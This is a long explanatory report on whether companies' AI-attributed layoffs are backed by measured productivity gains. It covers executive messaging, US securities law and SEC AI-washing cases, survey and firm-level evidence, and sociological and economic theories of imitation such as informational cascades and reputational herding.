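Companies that were not laying people off told investors similar things. JPMorgan Chase's finance chief told analysts that the bank had "a very strong bias against" hiring reflexively, and that it saw productivity gains from AI. According to Fortune (2025), a small workforce was becoming a "badge of honor" among the chief executives of large companies. Some chief executives also cite AI when they cut jobs because it motivates the remaining staff to adopt the technology, according to Brady (2026).

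In May 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cut about 700 jobs, and its chief executive described plans to rebuild around smaller, "AI-native" teams. By then some leaders of AI companies were more cautious. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said AI had so far eliminated fewer entry-level white-collar jobs than he had expected.

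Over the summer, several companies cut jobs and denied that AI was replacing people. When Microsoft eliminated 4,800 roles in July, its head of personnel said that AI was not replacing those roles but was changing how work gets done. In August the online marketplace Etsy said its 220 cuts "weren't driven by AI", but acknowledged that the technology was changing the skills it needed. An Etsy spokesperson told Axios that the company had chosen this wording to acknowledge both points.

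The obvious reason for the change is that boasting had become risky. Axios cites an August CBS News and YouGov poll in which 61% of American adults said AI would mean fewer economic opportunities for most people. Communications advisers told Axios that an AI "victory lap" during layoffs would alienate employees and recruits. But investors still wanted proof that spending on AI was paying off.

This makes the wording poor evidence of why firms cut jobs. Klarna's claim in 2024 and Etsy's denial in 2026 both suited the audience of the time. Axios also chose a handful of well-known companies, so its review can't show how many executives changed their tone. The Israeli news site וואלה reported in *לא בגלל ה-AI?* (2026) that mentions of AI and layoffs together on investor calls rose from under five a quarter to more than a hundred in four years, according to the market research company AlphaSense.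 That count can include executives who denied the connection.

The new caution fits the sharp fall in AI-attributed cuts between July and October. Some of that fall may reflect a change in how companies described their cuts, as Andy Challenger had predicted. July's total would have been 44% higher if Microsoft had said that AI was replacing the 4,800 staff it cut, assuming the count did not already include them. Some companies were less cautious by November, when Procter & Gamble and Allstate both tied large cuts to AI.

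### Why a forecast is legally safer

US securities law lets shareholders sue a company that misleads them about something important, but it protects forecasts more than statements of fact. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a company is protected if it labels a "forward-looking statement" as a forecast and names the important risks that could make it wrong. Even without such warnings, shareholders must prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false.

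This is why earnings calls usually open with warnings that refer listeners to a written list of risks. Similar notices accompany other talks to investors. Goldman Sachs (2026) attached one to its remarks at a February conference, pointing to the risk factors in its annual report and adding that the remarks were current only on the day it made them.

If an insurer's chief executive says, "We expect AI to let us run claims with a fifth fewer staff by 2028," the forecast is very hard to sue over, provided it comes with suitable warnings. The statement "Our AI system already settles 60% of claims without human help" gets no such protection, because it describes the present and the company's records could prove it false. Vague statements such as "AI is transforming how we work" are also usually safe from lawsuits, since American courts tend to treat general enthusiasm as something no reasonable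 investor would rely on.

About 95% of what executives say about AI and productivity is therefore forecasts, the legally safest kind of statement. Lawyers may have encouraged this, in which case some firms have measured gains they prefer not to announce. But the same protection covers forecasts about other kinds of productivity, and executives still describe those gains in the past or present tense about a quarter of the time. Fear of lawsuits probably explains only part of the difference.

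The protection applies only to private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, can still bring a case over a misleading forecast.

### Cases against firms that overstated their AI

The SEC brought its first cases over AI washing in March 2024, against two small investment advisers. Delphia paid $225,000 after falsely claiming that it used its clients' data to power AI investment strategies. Global Predictions paid $175,000 after calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" without evidence. State of AI's *AI-Washing Liability* describes these settlements as warning shots. The penalties were small, but the cases showed that the SEC could punish misleading claims about AI under existing law.

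In January 2025 the SEC took action against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had said the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in on most orders. That April the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when contract workers did it by hand. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, such cases follow a familiar pattern in which a company claims its technology does something it can't do, or can do only with help the company hasn't disclosed.

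Shareholders have also sued companies over their statements about AI. The consultancy CRA (2026) counted 87 such class actions between 2021 and the first quarter of 2026. The annual number rose from 9 in 2023 to 23 in 2024, then fell to 21 in 2025, even as executives talked about AI more. Labaton's *Consequences Clear for Firms that are AI Washing* cites rulings against companies including the property site Zillow as evidence that shareholders can win when the company's claim is specific and verifiable. Labaton represents shareholders in such suits, so it has an interest in making them sound promising, but its point about specific claims also fits the SEC's cases.

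The SEC's September 2026 cases concerned scams in which hundreds of small investors lost more than $15 million to fake AI trading schemes, as Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports. Its enforcement chief, David Woodcock, then told Reuters that the agency was reviewing what AI companies disclose to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* adds that the agency is also looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. That could in principle include companies that give a false explanation for layoffs.

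No regulator or shareholder appears to have brought such a case by early December 2026, although a recent lower-court filing could have escaped notice. In May, the lawyers King, Coleman and Janvier (2026) noted in *Operational AI Washing* that most litigation and enforcement had concerned products. In March, David Shargel, a lawyer at Bracewell, had warned that companies could face "serious repercussions" if regulators thought a layoff explanation had misled investors (Bracewell, 2026).

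A layoff case would be harder to win than one like Presto's. Shareholders would have to show that the company's explanation for the layoffs was false, that executives knew this or were reckless about it, and that the share price fell when the truth came out. For example, a company might dismiss 1,000 support staff and say an AI system now does their work. Shareholders would have a plausible case if the company rehired 600 of them six months later, admitted that the system had never worked, and then saw its shares fall by 10%.

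The same company would face much less legal risk if it had said only that it expected AI to do the work within a year. The law therefore gives firms some reason not to claim that AI can already do the work when they only expect it to, but hardly any reason to test that expectation before dismissing people. Pretextual cuts, in which AI is only an excuse, are the hardest to catch because the proof would usually be in private emails or board papers. Shargel pointed out that staff tend to know how much AI their employer actually uses, so dismissed employees could be useful witnesses.

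## Have firms measured gains large enough to justify the cuts?

A firm that dismisses people because of AI is betting that the remaining staff can do all the work with the software's help. The gain in output per employee needed to keep total output steady rises faster than the size of the cut. Atlassian dismissed a tenth of its workforce and would need an 11% gain. Block dismissed about 40% and would need 67%. Salesforce reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, so it would need to handle 80% more queries per remaining agent. A smaller gain can still make a cut profitable if the firm saves more in wages than it loses in sales, but the firm is then doing less work, and AI has not replaced everyone who left.

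Researchers have found useful gains on single tasks. *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) reviews several of these studies. When a large American company gave an AI assistant to 5,172 customer support agents in stages, average productivity rose by 15%. In field experiments, software developers with an AI tool completed 26% more tasks. If demand for their work stayed the same, gains of that size could let those teams do it with 13% and 21% fewer people, respectively. Both studies used older tools than firms have now, so the gains may be larger today.

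Saving time on a task does not always reduce the number of people a firm needs. In another trial from the same review, 7,137 office workers had access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant for six months. Those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email, but the researchers detected no change in the quantity or mix of tasks they did. Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week. To turn that saving into job cuts, a firm has to reorganise the work so that the saved hours add up to whole jobs, which is much harder than buying software.

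### What executives report about their own firms

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked the same questions of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They ran the survey between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through panels that central banks run. Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. The American and British panels don't pay their members, and their staff verify members' identities. These precautions matter because, by one estimate the researchers cite, up to 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups are impostors.

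In two matching questions, executives reported how adopting AI technologies had, over the past three years, affected the number of employees and sales per employee, the survey's measure of productivity. They chose from five answers, ranging from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%, and then gave a forecast for the next three years on the same scale.

Although 69% of firms used AI, more than 90% reported that it had not affected their employment, and 89% reported no effect on productivity. The researchers calculated averages by counting small changes as 2.5% and large ones as 7.5%. By this estimate, AI had raised productivity by an average of 0.29% over three years and left employment almost unchanged. In the United States it had lowered employment by 0.09%.

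If that American figure held for the whole economy, there would be roughly 140,000 fewer jobs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 71,825 AI-attributed cuts from 2023 to the end of 2025. The two numbers measure different things, and the survey's margin of error is probably about as large as its estimate, but both indicate that the effect was tiny. The survey is good evidence about typical firms but weak evidence about the few that announced large cuts, because a sample of about 1,000 American firms will contain hardly any companies of Amazon's size.

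The same executives expected much more from the next three years, forecasting on average that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%. American executives forecast 2.3% and 1.2% respectively. In Britain the expected fall in employment grew from 0.8% in early 2025 to 1.4% around the end of the year. The researchers also asked some of the British firms that expected to shrink how they would do it. About two-thirds of the reduction was to come from hiring fewer people, which layoff counts would miss.

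These forecasts deserve some trust. Executives on the panels have forecast their own firms' sales and employment for years, and researchers could compare those forecasts with the results. In one panel, a firm that forecast 10 points more employment growth than another grew about 5 points more, which suggests that executives can tell roughly where their firms are heading. But they have no such record of forecasting the effects of AI. Even if the American forecast is right, a gain of 2.3% would offset a staff cut of little more than 2%.

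The survey's main weakness is its timing. According to Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026), Dorsey told analysts in February that AI models had become an order of magnitude more capable in December 2025. If he was right, a survey that ended in January and asked about the previous three years would have missed most of the effect. Yotzov and colleagues planned to repeat the survey twice a year from 2026, which should eventually settle the question.

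### Why reported gains exceed the implied ones

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American finance executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. They measured AI's effect on productivity in two ways, and for 2025 one estimate was three times the other.

The *Internet Appendix to “Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce”* (2026) contains the questions put to executives. One was "how has your firm's use of AI affected the following outcomes" over the previous year, with outcomes including output per worker, total employment and revenue. Executives answered in bands, such as "1 to 5%" or "5.1 to 10%", and the researchers used roughly the middle of each band. In a second question, executives gave forecasts for the next 12 months.

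The answers about output per worker give the reported gain. The researchers then calculated an implied gain from the answers about revenue and employment:

*implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI*

Suppose a finance chief answers that AI raised output per worker by 5.1 to 10%, raised revenue by 1 to 5% and left employment unchanged. At the midpoints of those ranges, the reported gain in output per worker is about 7.5%, but the gain implied by the revenue and employment answers is only 3%.

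| | 2025 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported gain in output per worker | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied gain (revenue growth minus employment growth) | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The researchers think the gap reflects a delay. Staff who work faster with AI may spend the saved time learning and experimenting, and better products may take a while to bring in more money. They note that the gain executives reported for 2025 is about the same as the implied gain for 2026, which could mean revenue lags by about a year. Such a lag would fit the pattern of earlier technologies, and some economists treat it as a reason to cut jobs early. But the 2025 figure was the executives' own estimate and the 2026 figure was a forecast. Executives may have overestimated how much AI was helping.

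The implied measure also counts any job cut that an executive attributes to AI as a productivity gain. Suppose a firm dismisses 3% of its staff because orders are falling, but its finance chief attributes the cut to AI and reports that AI had no effect on revenue. The formula then gives a 3% productivity gain from AI, although the software did nothing. In 2025 this hardly mattered, because executives reported that AI had changed employment by only about 0.01%. For 2026, large firms expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7%, which would account for more than a quarter of the 2.4% productivity gain implied by their answers.

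Firms that rated lower labour costs as a very important reason for investing in AI expected employment in 2026 to be about one percentage point lower than other firms did, but their implied productivity gain was not reliably higher. The gains were larger at firms that wanted to improve their products or reach customers better. These are correlations among fewer than 400 firms, so they can't show that cutting staff fails, but they don't support the idea that the gains come from cutting staff.

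Averages can hide a few firms with very large gains. At most one executive in ten reported that AI had raised output per worker by more than 10% in 2025. Atlassian would need a gain of 11% to justify its cut, which would be among the best results in the survey, and Block would need six times as much. The survey's top band has no upper limit, so we can't rule out that some firm achieved a gain that large.

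Baslandze and colleagues also estimated that AI would reduce American employment by about 500,000 jobs, or less than 0.4%, in 2026. Employers attributed only 142,393 cuts to AI in the first eleven months of that year. Firms may be shrinking mostly by leaving posts empty, as the British executives expected, or the forecast may have been too high.

### Cutting before the system works

In December 2025 Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan, a consultant, surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. Only 2% of organisations had made large job cuts tied to AI they had put into use, while nearly 90% had reduced or frozen hiring because they expected gains later. Davenport and Srinivasan discussed the results in Harvard Business Review, and a press release from the Return on AI Institute, *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating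 AI Value* (2026), summarises their full report.

The headline ratio of thirty to one implies that about 60% had cut jobs in anticipation. It probably exaggerates the difference, because the 2% includes only large cuts and the 60% seems to include cuts of any size. A firm that dismissed 3% of its staff after a successful trial would not count towards the 2%. The release doesn't give the wording of the questions, so it is unclear what executives understood by "in anticipation". The institute also sells advice on measuring the value of AI, so it benefits from a finding that firms act without measuring.

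The survey is also hard to reconcile with the central banks' results from the same winter, in which more than 90% of firms reported that AI had not affected their employment. The questions may explain part of the conflict, since an executive who has frozen hiring because of what AI might do next year could truthfully answer that adopting AI has not affected headcount so far. The samples probably differ too, because senior executives who agree to a survey about AI are likely to work at firms that are actively pursuing it. The central banks' panels represent ordinary firms better, so the survey's 90% figure for hiring should not be applied to the whole economy. The 2% figure is more believable because executives have little reason to understate how many of their cuts rest on working systems.

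Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025, all at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue that were testing or using AI agents or other automation. About 80% reported staff cuts. Companies with high returns on the technology had cut staff at nearly the same rate as companies with modest or negative returns.

If firms usually cut jobs after seeing a system do the work, cuts should be more common where the systems succeeded. Gartner's result is only modest evidence that many firms cut whether or not the technology was paying off. The comparison group is small, since only about 70 of the companies had made no cuts, and some of the reductions may have had nothing to do with automation. A company whose AI works well might also keep its staff and take on more business. Layoffs could even lower the returns by souring the remaining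 employees on AI, as researchers writing in Fortune (2026) argue.

### What changed by the middle of 2026

The consultancy McKinsey ran a later survey between 4 May and 8 June, in the spring when AI-attributed cuts peaked. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 1,719 people. Companies were using AI much more than they had a year earlier. Among those with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share using agents at scale had risen from 27% to 40%.

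Although 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, 37% credited it with any contribution to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and also called its impact significant. This gap resembles the one among the finance chiefs, and it had lasted another half year while the tools improved.

Results for single departments were better. Among respondents whose organisations used AI in service operations, 38% reported that it had lowered costs there over the past year, and 7% reported a fall of 20% or more. Deep cuts to support staff like those at Salesforce could be justified at some companies in that 7%. But lower costs don't prove that the cuts were justified, because a company that dismisses half its support staff will report lower costs even if customers no longer get answers.

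Forecasts of job losses have also exceeded the losses later reported. In the 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce in the coming year. In 2026, only about half that share said it had, yet the share expecting a reduction in the following year rose to 39%. The respondents were not necessarily the same people in both years, and many were too junior to know why jobs were lost. But the gap between the 2025 forecast and the reported losses is a good reason to discount newer forecasts, including the finance chiefs' figure of 500,000 jobs.

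Models have improved a great deal since June 2026, so a survey from that month can't show what they do for firms now. It is still relevant to the cuts employers announced before then, because those employers could only have measured the systems they had at the time.

### Evidence from company accounts

Rice and Guerrini, economists at the Central Bank of Ireland and the European Central Bank, looked for AI's effects in company accounts rather than in surveys, which depend on what executives believe. They found signs of real change and presented their results at a Bank of Finland conference in June 2026.

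Their data cover 13,331 listed firms around the world from 2010 to 2025. A language model marked sentences in the firms' earnings calls in which a company described using, testing or investing in AI, rather than just talking about it in general. Its labels matched those of human readers on 87% of 500 test sentences. The economists counted a firm as a sustained adopter once it had described such activity in two consecutive quarters.

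Adopters tend to be larger and to grow faster than other firms, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The economists paired each of 1,296 adopters with a similar non-adopter in the same sector and compared how the two firms developed. Employment in the two groups had followed similar paths before adoption.

From the end of 2022, when ChatGPT was released, adopters' employment grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than their partners'. Their revenue per employee grew about 1.6 points faster, although this result is only marginally significant. In earlier years, adopters' revenue suffered and their employment showed no clear change. The economists interpret the shift as a sign that generative AI had begun to replace labour.

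The effect is worth taking seriously but small compared with the cuts in the news. A firm with 10,000 employees would have about 70 fewer after a year, while Block cut more than 4,000. A firm could lose 70 people by not replacing some of those who leave. Over the whole period, the effect was clearest in middle-sized firms, and the economists detected none among the largest, which make most of the headline announcements. The estimate also depends on method. In a March draft that grouped firms by when they first mentioned AI, the slowdown for the later group was 1.7 points.

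Slower hiring at firms that talk about AI also doesn't prove that AI did the work. The economists warn that higher interest rates, the slump in technology shares, and restructuring plans that coincided with AI announcements could all distort the result. A firm that hired too many people in 2021, shed them in 2023 and praised AI on its earnings calls would look the same in the data as one that had replaced them with software. Its revenue per employee would rise too, since the same sales would be divided among fewer people. The method also counts investment in AI as adoption, so job cuts made to pay for that investment would look the same.

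Another study of company accounts, a European Investment Bank working paper cited by Rice and Guerrini, found that AI adoption raised labour productivity at European firms by about 4% and that job losses did not drive the gain.

### Freelancers lose work without being laid off

The clearest evidence that firms pay for AI instead of people comes from freelance work. *Payrolls to Prompts*, a paper from early 2026, uses payment records from a company that manages business expenses. Firms that had relied most on online freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT later cut that spending and raised their AI spending more than other firms did. Among these firms, AI spending rose by about three cents for each dollar they cut from freelance spending.

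The three cents could mean that AI does the same work at a thirtieth of the price, or that some firms stopped ordering the work or had their own employees do it with AI. Research on freelancers also suggests replacement. A study by Teutloff and colleagues, which Yotzov and colleagues cite, found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell by 20% to 50% after ChatGPT appeared, while demand for machine learning programmers rose by 24%.

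This evidence has little bearing on payroll jobs, despite the paper's title. A freelance translation is a separate product that a buyer can compare with a machine's version and then stop ordering. An employee does many tasks, attends meetings and knows how the firm works, so a firm that automates one task still needs someone to do the rest of the job.

### More code, but not much more software

Programming is where firms claim the largest gains, and two studies from 2026 show how much the result depends on what they measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, published in July by He and colleagues, studied 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, so the extra work was not obviously worse.

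On these figures, the company could in theory have kept its old output with half the developers, though someone would still have to review the code and decide what to build. But management had set a target for pull requests, and developers can easily raise the count, for example by splitting one change into two. The company also told its staff to produce more, so the study can't show what would have happened if the company had dismissed half its developers.

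Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared coding activity with software releases and downloads. According to an account MIT Sloan published in September, AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. A firm that wanted to keep output constant would be able to spare 64% of its developers if it measured output by the largest rise in coding activity, 23% if it used releases, and possibly none if it used downloads.

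Downloads are a harsh test. People don't install more software just because more exists, and useful products can take time to gain users. Releases are probably the fairest of the three measures for a firm deciding on staffing, but executives on earnings calls tend to quote figures about code, which are the easiest to collect and the most flattering.

### Young workers

The strongest sign that AI is affecting employees is among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists at Stanford, reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Earlier versions of their research, based on records from the payroll company ADP, put the gap at 13% and then 16%. The gap seems to have widened as AI improved, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

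The finding in the August paper, *No Widespread Displacement*, fits slower hiring better than mass layoffs. A firm that normally recruits 100 graduates a year and then stops will soon have far fewer young employees without dismissing anyone. The study therefore supports the executives who expected to shrink their workforces by hiring less, but gives little support to companies that dismissed experienced staff.

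Young people's prospects also worsened for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom. An earlier version of the study allowed for this by comparing workers within the same firm, so that one employer's bad year would not distort the result. This comparison makes AI a more likely explanation but can't exclude others, such as firms moving junior programming work abroad. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment up to 2024, though most of the improvement in the technology came later.

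The payroll data also can't show whether AI does the juniors' work or managers only expect it to, because a firm that stops hiring graduates has the same gap in its payroll in either case. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), a survey experiment published in November, researchers described to firms a need for extra capacity, varied the type of task, and asked how likely the company would be to use AI "instead of hiring an additional entry-level employee". The vacancy was hypothetical, so the answers measure firms' willingness to rely on AI and not whether it can do the job.

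## Why would a firm copy others without evidence of its own?

A firm that has never measured what AI does for its own work can still see what its competitors announce. Sociologists call it mimetic adoption when a firm takes up a practice because other organisations have it, rather than because of evidence about its own case.

Firms can copy the purchase of AI tools, the job cuts, or only the explanation for the cuts, and the costs differ enormously. The typical company spends little per employee on AI and can stop at any time. Dismissing a tenth of the staff is expensive and hard to undo. Replacing "restructuring" with "AI" in a layoff announcement costs almost nothing. Firms may therefore copy each other's wording without copying each other's layoffs.

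Sociologists and economists developed four main explanations of such copying between 1977 and 1996, long before generative AI.

### Copying to look well run

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike. An organisation may give in to another organisation it depends on, such as a government that funds it. It may hire people who trained in the same professions and bring the same ideas from one employer to the next. And when it is unsure what to do, it may copy others that seem successful.

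Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, recounts one of the cases behind the theory. WNET, a public television station in New York made up of many small, independent departments, had lost much of its government funding. Its consultants recommended a more top-down structure that would make it "seem modern", and it ended up looking like any other broadcaster.

Uncertainty is the most important condition for this kind of copying, and AI creates a lot of it. The head of an insurance company can't easily predict how many claims clerks the company will need in two years, but can see that two rivals have announced AI programmes.

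In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished an organisation's formal structure, meaning its departments, policies and programmes, from the work people do each day. They argued that organisations adopt the structures their society considers rational, and that this earns them legitimacy. Investors, customers and regulators then trust and support them, whether or not the structures make the work more efficient. In one of their examples, a firm employs economists whose analyses may go unread, but the analyses reassure investors and, if a plan fails, help managers show that they acted prudently. An AI strategy could be useful in the same way.

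A structure that a firm adopts for appearance may get in the way of the work. According to Meyer and Rowan, organisations deal with this by decoupling, which means they keep the formal structure and let daily work go on largely as before. They also avoid inspection, because measuring the results would expose the gap between the structure and the work. This could explain why most large companies discuss AI on earnings calls but few quantify its benefits. But AI's effect is also difficult to measure, and a firm with real gains may not have measured them yet.

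Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. Staff who believe in the organisation often make things work informally, out of sight. With AI, a company might announce that software now handles its claims while clerks quietly correct the software's mistakes.

Layoffs are much harder to decouple from a firm's actual work than software purchases, because dismissed employees really do leave, while 5,000 licences can go unused. A firm can still make a cut that exists largely on paper by announcing a large reduction over four years and then meeting most of it by not replacing people who leave, or by hiring contractors. Appearances should also count for less in a call centre than in a strategy department, because Meyer and Rowan expected efficiency to matter more where outsiders can easily judge the output.

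### Management fashion

Consultants have only a minor role in the iron cage theory, but they are central to Abrahamson's *Management Fashion* (1996). He defined a management fashion as a "relatively transitory collective belief" that some technique is at the forefront of rational management. He argued that some groups spread such beliefs for a living, including consulting firms, management gurus, the business press and business schools.

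The people around a company expect its managers to use efficient methods and to keep improving them. A technique that every firm has used for ten years no longer shows that managers are improving their methods, however well it works, so they keep needing new ones.

Abrahamson adapted his account of the supply of management fashions from research on publishing, music and film. Fashion setters create or collect many techniques, select those they think managers will want, make a persuasive case for each, and spread it. For instance, a consultancy might notice several firms trying small "AI-native" teams and pick out the most striking example. It might then write a report that leaves out the firms whose teams failed and argues that every company needs such teams, and promote it through conferences and magazines.

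Abrahamson stressed that managers also adopt fashionable techniques because they want help with real technical and economic problems, so following a fashion doesn't make them gullible. A technique can also rise and fall in popularity without being a fashion, for example if firms adopt it because a regulator requires it and drop it when the requirement ends. To show that AI layoffs are a fashion in his sense, a researcher would have to show that consultants, the press or similar promoters produced the belief behind the layoffs.

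*Managerial Fads and Fashions* (Abrahamson, 1991) criticised research on innovation for assuming that innovations benefit the organisations that adopt them. That assumption made it hard to ask why inefficient practices spread or why firms reject efficient ones. Abrahamson concluded that the processes behind good and bad adoptions may operate at the same time. The same is probably true of AI, which can be very useful to some firms while others buy it because consultants told them everyone was doing so.

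The closest parallel for job cuts comes from universities. Mikaila Arthur of Rhode Island College studied the restructuring of West Virginia University and others that used higher education consultants. She argues that the consultants set off imitation among universities, and that neither their self-promotion nor administrators' enthusiasm for austerity is enough to explain why universities restructure on consultants' advice. An employer that hires a consultancy to plan its AI layoffs may likewise be copying the consultancy's other clients without knowing who they are.

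Management fashions can end quickly. Quality circles are meetings in which workers discuss how to improve quality. More than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that took them up in the 1980s had dropped them by 1987.

### How a firm can sensibly ignore its own trial

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that firms can copy each other into a mistake even when they care only about making the right choice rather than about appearances.

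Suppose an AI system is worth buying either for every firm or for none, with equal probability. Each firm runs a private trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. The firms then decide one after another whether to buy. Each sees what the earlier firms chose but not their trial results, and tosses a coin if its evidence is evenly balanced.

Suppose the system is worth buying. The first firm relies only on its own trial, which goes well with probability 0.7, and buys if it does. If the first firm buys, the second also buys when its own trial goes well. If its trial goes badly, that result cancels the good result it infers from the first firm's purchase, so it tosses a coin. The probability that both buy is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595. The probability that both decline is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases they choose differently.

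| Choices of the first two firms | Probability if the system is worth buying | Probability if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy | 0.595 | 0.195 |
| Both decline | 0.195 | 0.595 |
| One buys, one declines | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Suppose the first two firms have bought and the third firm's trial goes badly. Two purchases are about three times as likely if the system is worth buying as if it is not (0.595 against 0.195), so the odds that it is worth buying are 3.05 to 1 before the trial. The bad trial multiplies those odds by 0.3/0.7, which lowers them to 1.31 to 1, or a 57% chance. The third firm therefore buys despite its bad trial.

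The third firm would have bought whether its own trial went well or badly, so its purchase gives the fourth firm no information. The fourth firm and every firm after it face the same calculation and also buy, which is called an informational cascade. A thousand purchases provide no more evidence than the first two, so the chance that the system is worth buying is still about 75%.

If the first two firms choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third firm is in the same position as the first. The chance that no cascade has begun falls to about 4% after four firms and below 0.1% after ten. About 75% of cascades (0.595/0.79) lead firms to the right choice. In the other 25%, nearly all firms end up buying a useless system or refusing a useful one.

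Copying is still sensible for each firm, which would be right only 70% of the time if it relied on its own trial. But the group does worse than it could, because even eleven firms that pooled their trial results and followed the majority would be right 92% of the time.

A better-informed first firm can make later firms less likely to choose correctly. If the first firm's trials are right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the second firm does better to copy the first than to follow its own trial. All the later firms then depend on one trial and are right 71% of the time instead of 75%. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that the best-informed will tend to go first, because they have the least to gain by waiting.

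In the case of job cuts, the private trial is a company's own test of, say, an AI customer service agent, and the public choices are announcements such as those by Klarna and Salesforce. A company whose test went badly might reasonably suspect that it had set the system up wrong, and cut staff anyway.

The model assumes a choice is equally valuable to everyone, but AI is worth more to some firms than to others. Bikhchandani and colleagues expected cascades to be rarer and to start later when values differ, although a firm that doesn't know its predecessors' circumstances may copy a choice that suits only them. Their model also makes the choice all or nothing, but they cite work by the economist In Ho Lee showing that people who can choose any amount generally converge on the right action, because the amount each one picks reveals what they know. Firms can buy AI for 50 people before buying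 it for 5,000, which would make a mistaken cascade in purchases less likely if other firms could see the amounts, but most companies don't publish them.

### How little evidence it takes to break a cascade

A cascade is fragile because it rests on the choices of its first few firms. Suppose that after a thousand firms have bought the system, a researcher publishes a study concluding that it isn't worth the money, and suppose such studies are right 65% of the time. The study is less reliable than any single firm's trial, but it still cuts the odds in the system's favour from 3.05:1 to 1.64:1. A firm whose own trial went badly now puts the chance that the system is worth buying at 41%, so it declines, while a firm whose trial went well still buys. Firms are again acting on their own evidence, so others can learn from what they do.

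A study that was right only 57% of the time would also be enough to make firms use their own trials again. After the 65% study, a purchase by the next firm restarts the cascade of purchases, while two refusals in a row start a cascade of refusals. Firms eventually switch to refusing a useless system 62% of the time and a good one 11% of the time.

Regular public evidence helps much more than a single study. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when private signals are right 75% of the time and there is no public evidence, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 98% with an average of ten public signals over the thousand decisions, each no more reliable than a private one.

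They also showed that a cascade can break simply because the right choice might have changed. In their example there is a 5% chance that the right choice switches after the hundredth person, but behaviour reverses more than 9% of the time, because people know that the original cascade rested on little evidence. AI systems improve so quickly that firms have good reason to wonder whether last year's choice is still right. A company that followed others in rejecting AI in 2024 could easily reverse after one impressive demonstration. But a layoff is harder to reverse than a purchase, because the people a company dismissed may have other jobs by the time it learns that the cascade was wrong.

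### Protecting a manager's reputation

Unlike someone in a cascade, who believes that copying is probably right, a manager worried about reputation may copy while believing that it is probably wrong. Scharfstein and Stein argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) that managers sometimes ignore substantial private information and mimic others' investments. This is wasteful for society but can be rational for a manager whose next job depends on seeming competent.

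In the model, outsiders can't see how well a manager thinks, so they judge ability by what the manager chose and how it turned out. Good managers tend to receive similar information because it reflects the truth, while poor managers receive noise. Making the same choice as others therefore looks like a sign of ability. If that choice fails, outsiders can blame bad luck that hit everyone, an excuse a manager who fails alone doesn't have.

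Scharfstein and Stein thought managers in their model would herd only if good managers' information was more alike than poor managers'. In a later comment, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that the managers would herd without this condition, except in degenerate cases.

Concern for reputation can lead an executive to copy a programme she expects to fail. In an invented example, a chief executive thinks an AI programme that every competitor has adopted has a 60% chance of failing. She would lose 2 points of reputation if she were wrong along with everyone else, and 10 if she were wrong alone. If she adopts the programme, her expected loss is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points. If she refuses, it is 0.4 × 10 = 4 points, because the programme may succeed without her. She would adopt it even if she thought it had an 80% chance of failing.

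The same reasoning applies to layoffs. If three competitors have each cut 10% of their staff and credited AI, a chief executive who keeps everyone has to explain to the board why the company needs more people than its rivals. Matching the 10% is easier to justify than cutting 3% or 25%, so this theory predicts that firms' cuts will be similar in size as well as timing.

Managers with secure positions should care less and move earlier. Block, Klarna, Salesforce, Atlassian and Coinbase all had founders as chief executives when they made their widely publicized announcements. That fits the prediction, but these are a few famous cases, and founders run many technology companies, which would probably adopt AI early anyway.

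### What to expect from each theory

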